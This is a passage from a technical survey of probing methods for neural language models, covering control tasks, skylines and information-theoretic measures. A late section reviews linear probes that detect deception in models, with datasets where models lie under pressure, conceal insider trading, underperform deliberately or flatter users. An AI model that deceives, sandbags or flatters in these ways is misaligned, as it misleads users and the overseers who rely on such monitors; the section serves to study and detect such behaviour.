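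To measure capacity with shuffled labels, a researcher has to report training accuracy. Earlier work did this to show that neural networks can fit pure noise. Hewitt and Liang instead assigned labels by word type to find out how expressive a probe is on a specific linguistic task.

### Control tasks based on position

The random label can depend on anything that recurs in the test data and that a probe might exploit, not just the word. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, made it depend on position. They had a language model reason step by step, then copied its internal state at one token of the reasoning into a second run, where the same model had to answer the question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. For Llama 3.1 8B, linear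 probes predicted these labels with a mean AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks.

States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by estimating each state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this in two ways.

| Labels | How they assigned them | Mean AUROC | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | By whether the copied state led to the correct answer | 0.836 | |
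| Origin control | One random label for all states at the same position | 0.615 | 0.221 |
| Within-position control | Real labels shuffled among states at the same position | 0.552 | 0.284 |

The origin control is the counterpart of Hewitt and Liang's task. Positions recur in new questions just as words recur in new sentences, so the probe can use what it memorized. The probe's AUROC of 0.615 on this control shows that a probe can recover some information about position.

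The within-position control more directly measures how much position could have contributed to the real result. It preserves the success rate at each position but breaks the link between labels and individual states, much as Jiang did by shuffling labels between sequences. A probe that uses only these success rates scores about 0.05 above chance, compared with 0.34 for the real probe, so position explains little of the result. However, some questions may be easier to recover at every position, and a probe that detected easy questions would beat both controls without distinguishing between states within a question.

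### The dispute over memorization

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that control tasks are unnatural. Tagging real English is difficult because words such as "love" are ambiguous, and a control task removes the ambiguity. The best solution to a control task is the per-word majority baseline, a lookup table with no learned weights. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing. The paper questions why researchers should penalize memorization, since knowing a language includes having memorized its words.

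The lack of ambiguity matters less than the paper suggests, because the control task is meant to measure memorization and does not need to resemble English. The complaint about penalizing memorization is stronger. Knowing that "the" is a determiner is real information about part of speech, and a representation is no worse for making it easy to recover. Memorization undermines a claim that the network works out a word's role from its context, but not a claim that the vectors are useful for tagging.

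*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends using the most accurate probe available, since a better probe gives a better estimate of the information in the representation. Hewitt and Liang had earlier given an example of how a larger probe can mislead. Their probe with a hidden layer often labelled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Their linear probe made this mistake less often. They suspect that the larger probe detected signs of "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, so the linear one must mislead more often. The two probes differ by 0.1 points in accuracy, which gives neither side much support.

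The paper also treats the near-tie between layer 2 and the untrained network as a reason to use a more complex probe. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that this would not help, since layer 2 beats the untrained network with the linear probe but falls slightly behind it when the probe has a hidden layer. An ideal probe could recover whatever information the untrained network preserves, so it would tend to hide the effect of training. The paper does acknowledge that a representation can make information easier to extract without adding any. Selectivity is at best a rough measure of how easily information can be extracted.

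Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two sides. They write a probe's average log loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, I(T; R) is the information that the representation contains about it, and KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities q are from the true ones, p. A low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well, which is the distinction Hewitt and Liang drew. Subtracting the real loss from the loss on a control task gives

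I(T; R) − [KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p_c ‖ q_c)] + constant,

where the subscript c marks the control task. The gain over a control function, which strips information from the representation and keeps the real labels, has an error of the same form. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two methods are equivalent apart from terms that don't matter for choosing a probe.

Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels violate this assumption because the word can largely be recovered from its vector, and the word determines the label. The term KL(p_c ‖ q_c) then measures how badly the probe memorizes, which varies from probe to probe and is what a control task is meant to detect. The proof applies much better to labels shuffled example by example.

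Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments also show only weak agreement between selectivity and gain. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because measuring the same control by accuracy and by loss gives similar correlations, between 0.06 and 0.18. But all of these correlations are weak, so a researcher who picked a probe by selectivity would often pick a different one by gain.

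### How the network affects control accuracy

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case that is hard to reconcile with this. Their prompting probe places 200 trained vectors before the input of the frozen language model GPT-2, which predicts the label itself, without a separate classifier. They compared this probe with ordinary probes at predicting part of speech, using both the trained GPT-2 and a version with random weights.

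| Probe | Trained, real task, % | Trained, control task, % | Selectivity, points | Random weights, real task, % | Random weights, control task, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The prompting probe has the lowest selectivity of the three. But when the network's weights are random, it barely beats the majority baseline of 12.58% on the real task, while the other probes score far higher, which suggests that the prompting probe learns the least by itself. Li and colleagues point out that control accuracy fell for all three probes when they randomized the network, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

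Because of this dependence, selectivity can't rank probes by capacity alone. The problem is worst for the prompting probe, because its trained vectors pass through every layer of GPT-2, and those layers can help memorize the labels. Control tasks are still useful, since Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers relies on the same dependence.

Li and colleagues found that resetting all of GPT-2's weights made it harder for probes to memorize random labels, whereas Hewitt and Liang found memorizing easier on their untrained network than on ELMo. Hewitt and Liang's network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, and Li and colleagues trained each probe for only one pass through the data. Either difference might explain the conflict.

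### Word pairs and whole sentences

Control tasks are harder to build when the property belongs to more than one word. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) probes for the grammatical phrase that joins two words, so its control task assigns a random label to each pair of word types. The paper notes that this makes the control task harder for the probe, because there are many more pairs than single words. Selectivity therefore tends to be higher even if the probe is just as good at memorizing.

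In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) extend the method to sequences of three tokens. They probe for statistics such as how likely a token is after the two before it, and for the control task they assign one random value to each triple. Many triples in a held-out text will not have occurred in training, so a probe can rarely use what it memorized, and selectivity moves closer to the raw score.

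This method doesn't work for whole sentences. Almost every sentence in a dataset is unique, so assigning a random label to each sentence type amounts to assigning one to each example, which is the shuffled-label test. This may explain Belinkov's doubt about extending control tasks to sentences. A researcher could assign labels by some recurring part of the sentence, such as its main verb, but would have to know in advance which part the probe might memorize.

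Splitting the data by word is often a better solution. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) trains probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, with no words or tokens shared between the training and test data. The paper argues that this makes control tasks unnecessary, because a memorized list of words would be useless at test time. The split does keep exact memorization from helping, but similar words can have similar vectors, so a probe can still use resemblances between training and test words.

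### Control datasets

Control tasks change the labels used to train the probe. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) instead changed the data used to train the network, to test whether a high probe score shows that the network needs the property for its own task. They trained their networks on natural language inference with MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. To build a control dataset for tense, they kept only the pairs whose main verbs are both in the past tense. Tense then can't help a network decide whether one sentence follows from the other, so there is no reason to encode it for this task. They built one similar dataset with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects.

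For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large random samples of MultiNLI, in which the property varies. They probed all the networks with the same sentences, in which the property also varies. They split these sentences so that no word carrying the label occurs in both the training and test data. The table gives the results for an encoder that averages the states of a BiLSTM, and guessing scores 50%.

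| Probe accuracy in % | Training pairs | Pretrained word vectors, property varies | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random initial word vectors, property varies | Random initial word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 69,652 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 102,452 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 43,178 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

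Holding the property constant barely changed probing accuracy, which fell by at most 2.6 points across the four encoders tested with pretrained word vectors. The usual network scored 82.9% on tense, but a network that had no use for tense scored 82.8%, so the first score doesn't show that inference requires tense. Much of the information evidently came from the pretrained word vectors, since the scores in the table fell by about 10 to 20 points when the word vectors started out random.

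The control datasets did not hold tense and number perfectly constant. Ravichander and colleagues identified both with automatic rules that matched the probing data's labels 88% to 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense dataset. They avoided this problem in an experiment with artificial strings of the letters a and b, where a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect its presence well above chance. Networks with smaller internal states retained less information about it.

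These results are strong evidence that a high probe score doesn't show what a network uses, but weaker evidence that training teaches networks to encode properties they don't need. Even with random initial word vectors, an encoder passes on information about which words a sentence contains, and Ravichander and colleagues did not report probe results for an untrained encoder. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the 63% to 69% in the last two columns is due to training.

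## Skylines as estimates of the best attainable score

A skyline is meant to estimate the best attainable score. A probe can beat every baseline, with high selectivity, and still fall well short of that score. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they use substitutes, which differ in how much they share with the probing experiment. The table lists the three substitutes that Belinkov gives, followed by two more.

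| Skyline | What it shares with the probing experiment | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement or label accuracy | The test items, or a sample of them | No network and no probe |
| Best published result | The task and, usually, the test data | The whole system and often its training data |
| Dedicated model from text to property | The text and the kind of label | The model learns its own representation, often from more labels |
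| Probe on a network trained for the property | The network's design, the probe and the probe's data | What the network learned to produce |
| Probe trained on the test distribution | The network, the type of probe and the test data | The data that trained the probe |

The gap between a probe's score and a skyline is easier to interpret when the two setups have more in common. If a published system beats a probe by ten points, the cause could be the system's design, its training data or the representation under study. If the skyline is the same probe trained on different data, the gap must come from those data or from chance.

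### Human judgement and label accuracy

Conneau and colleagues estimated an upper bound for each of their ten tasks. For predicting a sentence's length and identifying which word it contains, they set the bound at 100%, since a patient person could always find the answer. For the five tasks with labels from an automatic parser, one author with linguistic training checked the labels of 200 random test sentences per task, and the bound is the share of labels that were correct. For the three tasks with altered sentences, they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 1,000 sentences per task and took the majority answer.

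The label check measures how often the parser was right, so a method that makes the same mistakes as the parser can score above the bound.

One of the encoders was trained to turn sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings into grammatical trees, using trees from the same parser that had labelled the probing data. The table compares this encoder with other representations on the five parser-labelled tasks. All the encoders use the BiLSTM-max design.

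| Accuracy in % | Tense | Subject number | Object number | Top phrases | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-validated bound | 85.0 | 88.0 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Averaged word vectors | 89.1 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 68.1 | 37.1 |
| Encoder with random weights | 89.2 | 85.8 | 81.9 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Encoder trained on English–French translation | 89.5 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 51.7 |
| Encoder trained on the parser's trees | 90.9 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 89.6 | 63.8 |

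The last encoder exceeds four of the five bounds. Conneau and colleagues say its high scores are probably an artifact and conclude that it learned to mimic the parser's errors. The subject number results support this. The probe's predictions differ from only 4.9% of the labels, but about 12% of the labels are wrong, so the probe must have reproduced the wrong label for at least 7.1% of the sentences, or more than half of the parser's errors. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 83.1%, if every disagreement fell on a correct label, to 92.9%, if every disagreement fell on a wrong one.

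An encoder can exceed a bound without seeing the parser's trees. Even averaged word vectors exceed the bound for tense by 4.1 points. The probe learned from 100,000 sentences labelled by the parser, so it could learn any parser errors that follow a pattern in the words. Sampling error is another possible explanation, because with 200 sentences, a 95% interval around 85.0% runs from about 80% to 90%. The interval around the 88.0% for subject number runs from 83.5% to 92.5%, which includes the translation encoder's 90.3% but not the 95.1%.

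The crowdsourced bounds depend on how many people judged each sentence. Conneau and colleagues collected at least ten judgements per sentence, then kept only those from people who had rated at least ten control sentences with at least 90% accuracy. This left an average of 12 judgements per sentence for swapped words (bound 98.0%), but only 2.9 for swapped clauses (85.0%) and 2.5 for the odd word out (81.2%). If each person were right 75% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three would be right 84% of the time and a majority of eleven 97%. More judgements per sentence might therefore have raised the bounds for swapped clauses and the odd word out.

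They would not have raised them to 100%, because some altered sentences are acceptable. In one, "He pulled out the large round onion" replaces a sentence about a cork. People who judge that sentence acceptable are using language correctly but still get the item wrong. A classifier that relies on the dataset's statistical regularities could get it right, so these bounds don't limit classifiers either.

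### The best published result

A researcher can take a skyline from the literature instead of estimating one. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained linear probes on several language models, including ELMo and BERT. They compared the best probe on each task with the best published system that did not use pretrained contextual vectors. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of their tasks. GloVe is a set of word vectors that do not depend on context.

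| Task | Probe on GloVe | Best probe | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 90.49 | 97.31 | 97.96 |
| CCG supertags | 71.58 | 94.28 | 94.7 |
| Named entities | 53.22 | 84.44 | 91.38 |
| Grammatical errors | 14.94 | 46.46 | 39.83 |
| Role of a preposition | 40.79 | 79.61 | 66.89 |
| Function of a preposition | 51.54 | 90.13 | 78.29 |

On the last three tasks, a linear probe beats the supposed skyline by 7 to 13 points. The best probes there used BERT, which was pretrained on about 3.3 billion tokens, while the comparison excluded published systems that used similar pretraining. A published result is the best score for one kind of system at one date, so beating it doesn't mean a representation is close to the best attainable score. The probe for preposition roles, for example, still gets a fifth of them wrong.

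Published scores also need checking before use. The published system for prepositions had been tested on all prepositions, including multiword ones such as "in front of". The probes handled only single words, so Liu and colleagues rescored the system on single-word prepositions. However, their reference figures differ between the main comparison and an appendix. The best published result for grammatical errors is 39.83 in the main comparison and 34.76 in the appendix. For part of speech on a collection of web text, the two figures are 95.82 and 96.73. A probe on a weighted mix of BERT's layers scored 96.05, which is above the first figure but below the second.

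A skyline based on the best published score also goes out of date as systems improve. For CCG supertags, Belinkov and colleagues used a published score of 93.1% from 2015, which is 1.2 points above the 91.9% of their probe on a translation network. Liu and colleagues cite a 2016 system with 94.7%, which would put the same probe 2.8 points below the skyline.

### Networks trained for the property

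Researchers can instead build a skyline by training a model on the task. To estimate an upper bound for their ELMo probes, Liu and colleagues fed ELMo's frozen vectors into a two-layer bidirectional LSTM followed by a hidden layer. This model scored 90.05 on named entities, below the published 91.38, and 48.34 on grammatical errors, well above the published 39.83. But a smaller model, with a single one-directional LSTM, scored 48.90 on grammatical errors, so even a skyline built for the purpose can fall below the best attainable score.

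Belinkov and colleagues built two skylines that separate the effect of the representation from that of the classifier and its data. They probed networks that read text one character at a time and translate it into English, testing for morphological tags, which describe a word's grammatical form in full. For instance, the tag for the German "empfängt" ("receives") marks it as a finite verb in the third person singular, present tense, indicative mood.

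1. They ran automatic taggers over the text that had trained the translation networks.
2. They trained a linear probe on the translation network's states, using 11,000 to 15,000 of the tagged sentences.
3. For the dedicated skyline, they trained a second network, of the same type, to output a sentence's tags instead of its translation. It learned from the entire translation corpus.
4. For the matched skyline, they froze this second network and trained the same kind of linear probe on its states.

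| Morphological tags | Number of tags | Per-word majority, % | Translation network, % | Matched skyline, % | Dedicated skyline, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 509 | 68.3 | 80.5 | 89.6 | 92.7 |
| Czech | 1,004 | 70.4 | 85.2 | 90.5 | 95.7 |
| Russian | 602 | 74.8 | 87.7 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| French | 183 | 84.7 | 88.2 | 95.8 | 98.6 |

The dedicated skyline has two advantages over the translation probe: its representation was trained for tagging, and it produces the tags with a much larger model that learned from far more labels. The matched skyline, a linear probe on the tagging network, has only the first advantage. In Russian, the translation probe scores 6.5 points below the dedicated skyline and the matched skyline scores 3.7 points below it, so more than half of the shortfall remains even with a representation trained for the task. In French, the translation probe falls 10.4 points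 short, and the matched skyline only 2.8.

Belinkov and colleagues caution that even the matched comparison is "apples to oranges", because one network was trained to translate and the other to tag. For many purposes, that difference in training is what we want to study. The matched skyline estimates the score this kind of probe could reach on this kind of network if the network had been trained on the property, rather than the best score any method could reach from the text.

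The problem with the parser's labels also affects both skylines. Automatic taggers produced the labels, so the dedicated network's 98.6% in French means that it reproduces the tagger's output almost perfectly, including its mistakes. A translation network isn't trained to reproduce those mistakes, so part of its shortfall may come from cases where its representation is right and the tagger is wrong. Belinkov and colleagues don't report how accurate the taggers were on this text, so it's hard to know how large that part is.

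### The share of the gap closed

Comparing the four languages by raw score puts French first, although its per-word majority baseline is already 84.7%. A common remedy is to place each score on a scale from baseline to skyline:

share of the gap closed = (probe − baseline) / (skyline − baseline).

For German with the matched skyline, this is (80.5 − 68.3) / (89.6 − 68.3) = 12.2 / 21.3, or 57%. The last column of the table below uses a perfect score as the skyline.

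| Share of the gap closed | Matched skyline | Dedicated skyline | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 57% | 50% | 38% |
| Czech | 74% | 58% | 50% |
| Russian | 82% | 66% | 51% |
| French | 32% | 25% | 23% |

French ranks first by raw score but last when scores are compared with any of the three skylines. The translation network scores only 3.5 points higher on French than a table of each word's most common tag, while a network trained for tagging scores 11.1 points higher than the table. The raw score is high mainly because French has few tags and most words nearly always have the same tag each time they appear.

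The share of the gap between baseline and skyline that a probe closes is more informative than its raw score, but comparing these shares depends on several assumptions, including that the baseline and skyline are equally suitable in every language. The choice of skyline can also make a large difference. For part of speech, Belinkov and colleagues' German probe closes 80% of the gap to the matched skyline and the French one 63%, but with the dedicated skyline the two are almost equal, at 57% and 56%. On grammatical errors, Liu and colleagues' linear probe on ELMo scored 29.37, against a GloVe baseline of 14.94. It closes 43% of the gap to their larger model, 58% of the gap to the published result in their main comparison, and 73% of the gap to the one in their appendix.

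The ratio also gives every point between baseline and skyline equal weight. The first points above a per-word majority baseline may come from words whose neighbours indicate the right tag, and the last from rare forms that require understanding the whole sentence. In that case, a probe that closes half the gap has gained the easier points. Two probes with the same ratio may also have tagged different words correctly.

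Another assumption is that the probe can do whatever the baseline does. If a linear probe loses points on words that the per-word majority baseline gets right, those losses offset its gains on ambiguous words in the ratio. Conditional probing avoids this problem.

When the gap between the baseline and the skyline is small, the probe's share of it is unstable. With the matched skyline, raising the baseline by one point lowers the French share from 32% to 25%, and lowering it by one point raises the share to 37%. The same changes move the Czech share only between 72% and 75%. For English part of speech, the gap is just 5.9 points, so the probe's 97% share is sensitive to differences of a few tenths of a point.

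The share of the gap between baseline and skyline that an encoder closes can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. On Conneau and colleagues' subject-number task, with the human-validated bound as the skyline, the translation encoder closes 106% of the gap if the baseline is guessing and 139% if it is averaged word vectors. For the encoder trained on natural language inference, which scored 80.7%, the figures are 81% and −24%. Reporting these ratios without the underlying scores would hide how much they depend on the baseline.

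Error reduction is a special case of the same ratio. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict a city's coordinates from a language model's vector for its name, and measured the average error in kilometres. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, trained the probe again, and averaged the error over ten shuffles. They then computed

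probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task).

Error reduction equals the share of the gap closed when the score is the negative of the error, the control is the baseline, and a perfect prediction is the skyline. The "perfect score" column above shows error reduction against the per-word majority. This measure doesn't require estimating a skyline, but it assumes that zero error is attainable, which makes every probe look worse on tasks with noisy labels.

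For cities, a probe with a hidden layer reduced the error relative to the shuffled control by 0.67 with Word2Vec (older word vectors that ignore context), 0.59 with the larger BERT and 0.42 with GPT-2. Average errors were still roughly 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, so the probe could identify the right continent but not much more. The reductions are large because the control's errors are so large.

A control probe with a high error inflates the error reduction. Suppose the control probe fits the shuffled data so closely that its predictions for new cities resemble the values of randomly chosen cities. Its mean squared error is then twice that of always predicting the average, so a probe that has learned only the average gets an error reduction of 0.5. Something similar may have happened when Liétard and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the populations of countries. GPT-2 had the largest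 error of the six models on the real task, but also the largest error reduction (0.37), because its control error was unusually high.

The size of the reduction also depends on the error measure. Halving every error gives a reduction of 0.5 in kilometres but 0.75 in squared error. Liétard and colleagues used kilometres for coordinates and squared error for populations, so their figures for the two tasks are not comparable.

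### Probes trained on the test distribution

Probes for deception usually have to work in situations unlike those they were trained on. A natural skyline is a probe of the same kind trained on labelled examples from the dataset it is tested on. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained such skylines for ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers by the language model Gemma 2 9B, using 80% of each dataset for training and the remaining 20% for testing. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

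Natarajan and colleagues trained their general-purpose probes on much simpler material. The model receives an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by the start of a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the...". The statement is the same under both instructions, and the probe learns to identify the instruction from the model's internal state. They varied the wording of the instructions and tested the resulting probes on the ten datasets.

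| Instructions used to train the probe | Mean AUROC on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Default wording, such as "Pretend you are an honest person" | 0.689 |
| The single wording that did best on 150 validation examples | 0.721 |
| The best wording for each dataset, chosen by its test score | 0.797 |

If 0.993 is the skyline for all ten datasets, the best single wording closes about a tenth of the gap between the default probe and the skyline, and choosing a wording for each dataset closes just over a third. The second figure is optimistic because the wordings were chosen using the test data. However, when Natarajan and colleagues chose a probe on one half of a dataset, it was also the best of the 16 on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance. This suggests that much of the advantage of choosing a wording for each dataset is real.

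The gap between 0.721 and 0.993 comes from imperfect transfer between datasets. The skyline and the general-purpose probes are both linear classifiers on the same network's internal states, and both are tested on the same kinds of answers. The skyline's success shows that those states contain enough information for a linear probe to separate honest from deceptive answers within each dataset. The general-purpose probes fall short because the direction they learned from short factual statements ranks other kinds of answers less well.

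The default probe's scores on individual datasets range from 0.374 to 0.984. It does best when the model has to convince a user of something false. The lowest score comes from a dataset in which the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully admits a fault, and the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may be reacting to the model departing from what its role demands. A probe trained with instructions about giving convenient but inaccurate answers reached 0.697 on the same dataset.

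However, the skyline may overestimate what a general detector can achieve, because a probe trained on one dataset can use features of that dataset that have nothing to do with deception. For this reason, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, base their conclusions on other datasets. Their sycophancy data illustrate the problem. All the sycophantic replies agree with a user's false claim, but 29% of the candid replies also agree with the user, because the user was right. A probe that detected only agreement would have an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855 on these data. If none of the candid replies had agreed, its AUROC would have been 1.

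Some of the deception datasets are also small. One has 54 examples, which leaves about 11 for testing. If five of those answers are honest and six are deceptive, the AUROC is computed from 30 pairs, and one misordered pair lowers it from 1 to 0.967. A skyline of 0.993 or more on that dataset would therefore have to be a perfect score on 11 answers, which is weak evidence that the true AUROC is that high.

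Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used a second skyline that is closer to what a transferred probe could achieve. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other datasets. For this skyline, they trained probes on the test datasets using only the 100 directions in the model's internal states along which the role-playing data vary most.

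| AUROC | Reporting on insider trading | Confirming insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on role-playing | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Probe trained on the test dataset | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

For the second skyline, Yoo and Skapars used test labels to choose 7 to 15 of the 100 directions, but still trained the probe's weights on role-playing. The probe scored 0.929 on the first dataset and 0.832 on the third, so a probe trained on role-playing can transfer well if it is restricted to the right directions. They call this an upper bound on transfer, but it is strictly an estimate, because they added directions one at a time and might have missed a better combination.

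Their practical method uses no test data. A language model reads the training examples at the two extremes of each direction and judges whether the contrast between them is likely to generalise. Probes restricted to the 19 best-rated directions scored 0.881 and 0.662 on those two datasets, closing 78% and 25% of the gap to the second skyline. The shares would be 76% and 21% if measured against the probe trained on the test dataset. Yoo and Skapars give no share for the dataset on confirming insider trading, because the ordinary probe's score of 0.874 leaves too small a gap for the comparison to be informative.

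## Why a shortfall has several possible causes

A probe can fall below a skyline, or fail to beat a baseline, because the representation lacks information about the property or because the probe missed information that is there. The reference score also contains errors. Measuring performance by log loss, which is lower when the probe gives the true label a higher probability, helps separate these causes because log loss in bits can be compared directly with amounts of information.

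### Three terms in the gap

Zhu and Rudzicz's formula for a probe's expected log loss can be written more briefly as

probe loss = H(T | R) + KL_probe.

H(T | R) is again the uncertainty about the label T that remains once the representation R is known, and KL_probe is the extra loss from the probe's own error. This error is never negative, so a probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information in the representation:

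I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − probe loss.

For grammatical relations in English, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* reports a total uncertainty H(T) of 4.48 bits and a probe loss of 0.45 bits, so BERT's vectors contain at least 4.03 bits of information about the relation, or 90% of the total. In Marathi, the total is 4.01 bits and the loss is 1.39, so the lower bound is only 65%. But the English probe was trained on about 192,000 words and the Marathi probe on 2,624, so BERT's vectors may contain much more information about Marathi relations than this probe extracted.

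A skyline that reads the text S directly has a loss of H(T | S) + KL_skyline. Subtracting it from the probe's loss gives

gap = [H(T | R) − H(T | S)] + KL_probe − KL_skyline.

The term in brackets is the information about the label that the network lost when it turned the text into the representation. It can't be negative, because the network computed R from S. The skyline's error is subtracted, so a poor skyline makes the gap look smaller. The table gives three invented cases with the same two measured losses.

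| Bits | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty left by the text | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Uncertainty left by the representation | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Probe's error | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Skyline's error | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| **Measured probe loss** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Measured skyline loss** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Information lost | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

A researcher sees only the two measured losses and the gap of 0.30 bits between them, so they can't tell case A, where the network lost 0.30 bits, from case B, where it lost nothing. Even a gap of zero doesn't show that the representation kept all the information, since a skyline with a large error can hide a loss.

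A baseline can sometimes put a minimum on the probe's error. On Turkish parts of speech, the probe on BERT had a loss of 0.36 bits, and the probe on fastText vectors had a loss of 0.23. If the word can be recovered from BERT's vectors, an ideal probe on BERT would have a loss of at most 0.23 bits, so at least 0.13 of the 0.36 bits must be the probe's error. A researcher who saw only that BERT did worse than the baseline might have attributed the shortfall to BERT.

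### Wrong labels limit both scores

Wrong labels add to the uncertainty that remains with either the text or the representation. Suppose a property has two equally common values and the labels are wrong at random 12% of the time. No method can then exceed 88% accuracy on average, or get its loss below 0.53 bits. A method that is right about the true property with probability a will agree with the labels with probability

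0.12 + 0.76a.

A probe that is truly right 85% of the time would score 76.6%, and a skyline that is right 95% of the time would score 84.2%. The noise shrinks the gap from 10 points to 7.6.

Errors that follow a pattern can have the opposite effect, because a skyline trained on many automatic labels can learn to reproduce those errors. Belinkov and colleagues' dedicated taggers may have done this.

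### The argument that no information is lost

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues in three steps that the first term of the gap is always zero for networks such as BERT.

1. Assume that BERT never gives the same vector to two words in different sentences, or to two positions in one sentence. There are infinitely many possible vectors between any two values, and sentences can be listed one by one, so an exact coincidence is extremely unlikely.
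2. It follows that someone with unlimited computing power could work out the sentence from its vectors. BERT has an inverse.
3. Processing can't add information about the label. Turning the sentence into vectors therefore can't increase the information, and neither can turning the vectors back into the sentence. Since the second step ends with the original sentence, the first can't have lost anything either:

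I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S).

The two outer quantities are equal, so all three are equal. The same is true of a single word's vector if it identifies the whole sentence. The entire shortfall is then KL_probe − KL_skyline, which depends on how well the probe and the skyline extract the information. The paper's sceptical conclusion is that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the representation.

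The assumption is plausible for BERT. The paper ignores the limited precision of computers, but a vector of 768 numbers with 32 bits each has 24,576 bits, far more than it takes to encode an ordinary sentence. The assumption fails for some other representations, such as averaged word vectors. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average, so no probe could tell from it which noun came first.

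Where the assumption holds, it also holds for an untrained network, so mutual information can't show what training achieved, but ease of extraction can. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* calls for a formal definition of ease of extraction, and two other papers from 2020 offer one.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure the information that a limited observer can use. They start with a predictive family V, such as all linear probes. Every family must include the option of ignoring the input, which ensures that an extra input never counts as harmful. The remaining uncertainty, H_V(T | R), is the lowest expected log loss that any member of the family can achieve with R. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that R provides:

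I_V(R → T) = H_V(T | ∅) − H_V(T | R),

where ∅ means no input. If V includes every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information.

Their example is an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, anyone could decrypt it, so it contains as much information about its subject as the plain text does. But a program that can only process ordinary language can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can't create mutual information. A network's layers can do the same for a linear probe by turning a property that depends on the whole sentence into one that a weighted sum can detect.

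Xu and colleagues also prove that researchers can estimate usable information reliably from a sample if the family isn't too complex. For typical families, the error bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the sample halves the bound. No comparable guarantee exists for estimating mutual information between high-dimensional vectors and labels.

Their definition also divides the probe's error into two parts:

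KL_probe = [H_V(T | R) − H(T | R)] + [probe loss − H_V(T | R)].

The first part is the error that even the best probe in the family would make. The second is training error, which arises because the researcher may not have found that best probe with the available labels. In case B above, the probe's error of 0.35 bits might consist of 0.30 bits from using a linear probe and 0.05 from having too few labels, or the reverse. A larger probe would help in the first situation and more labels in the second.

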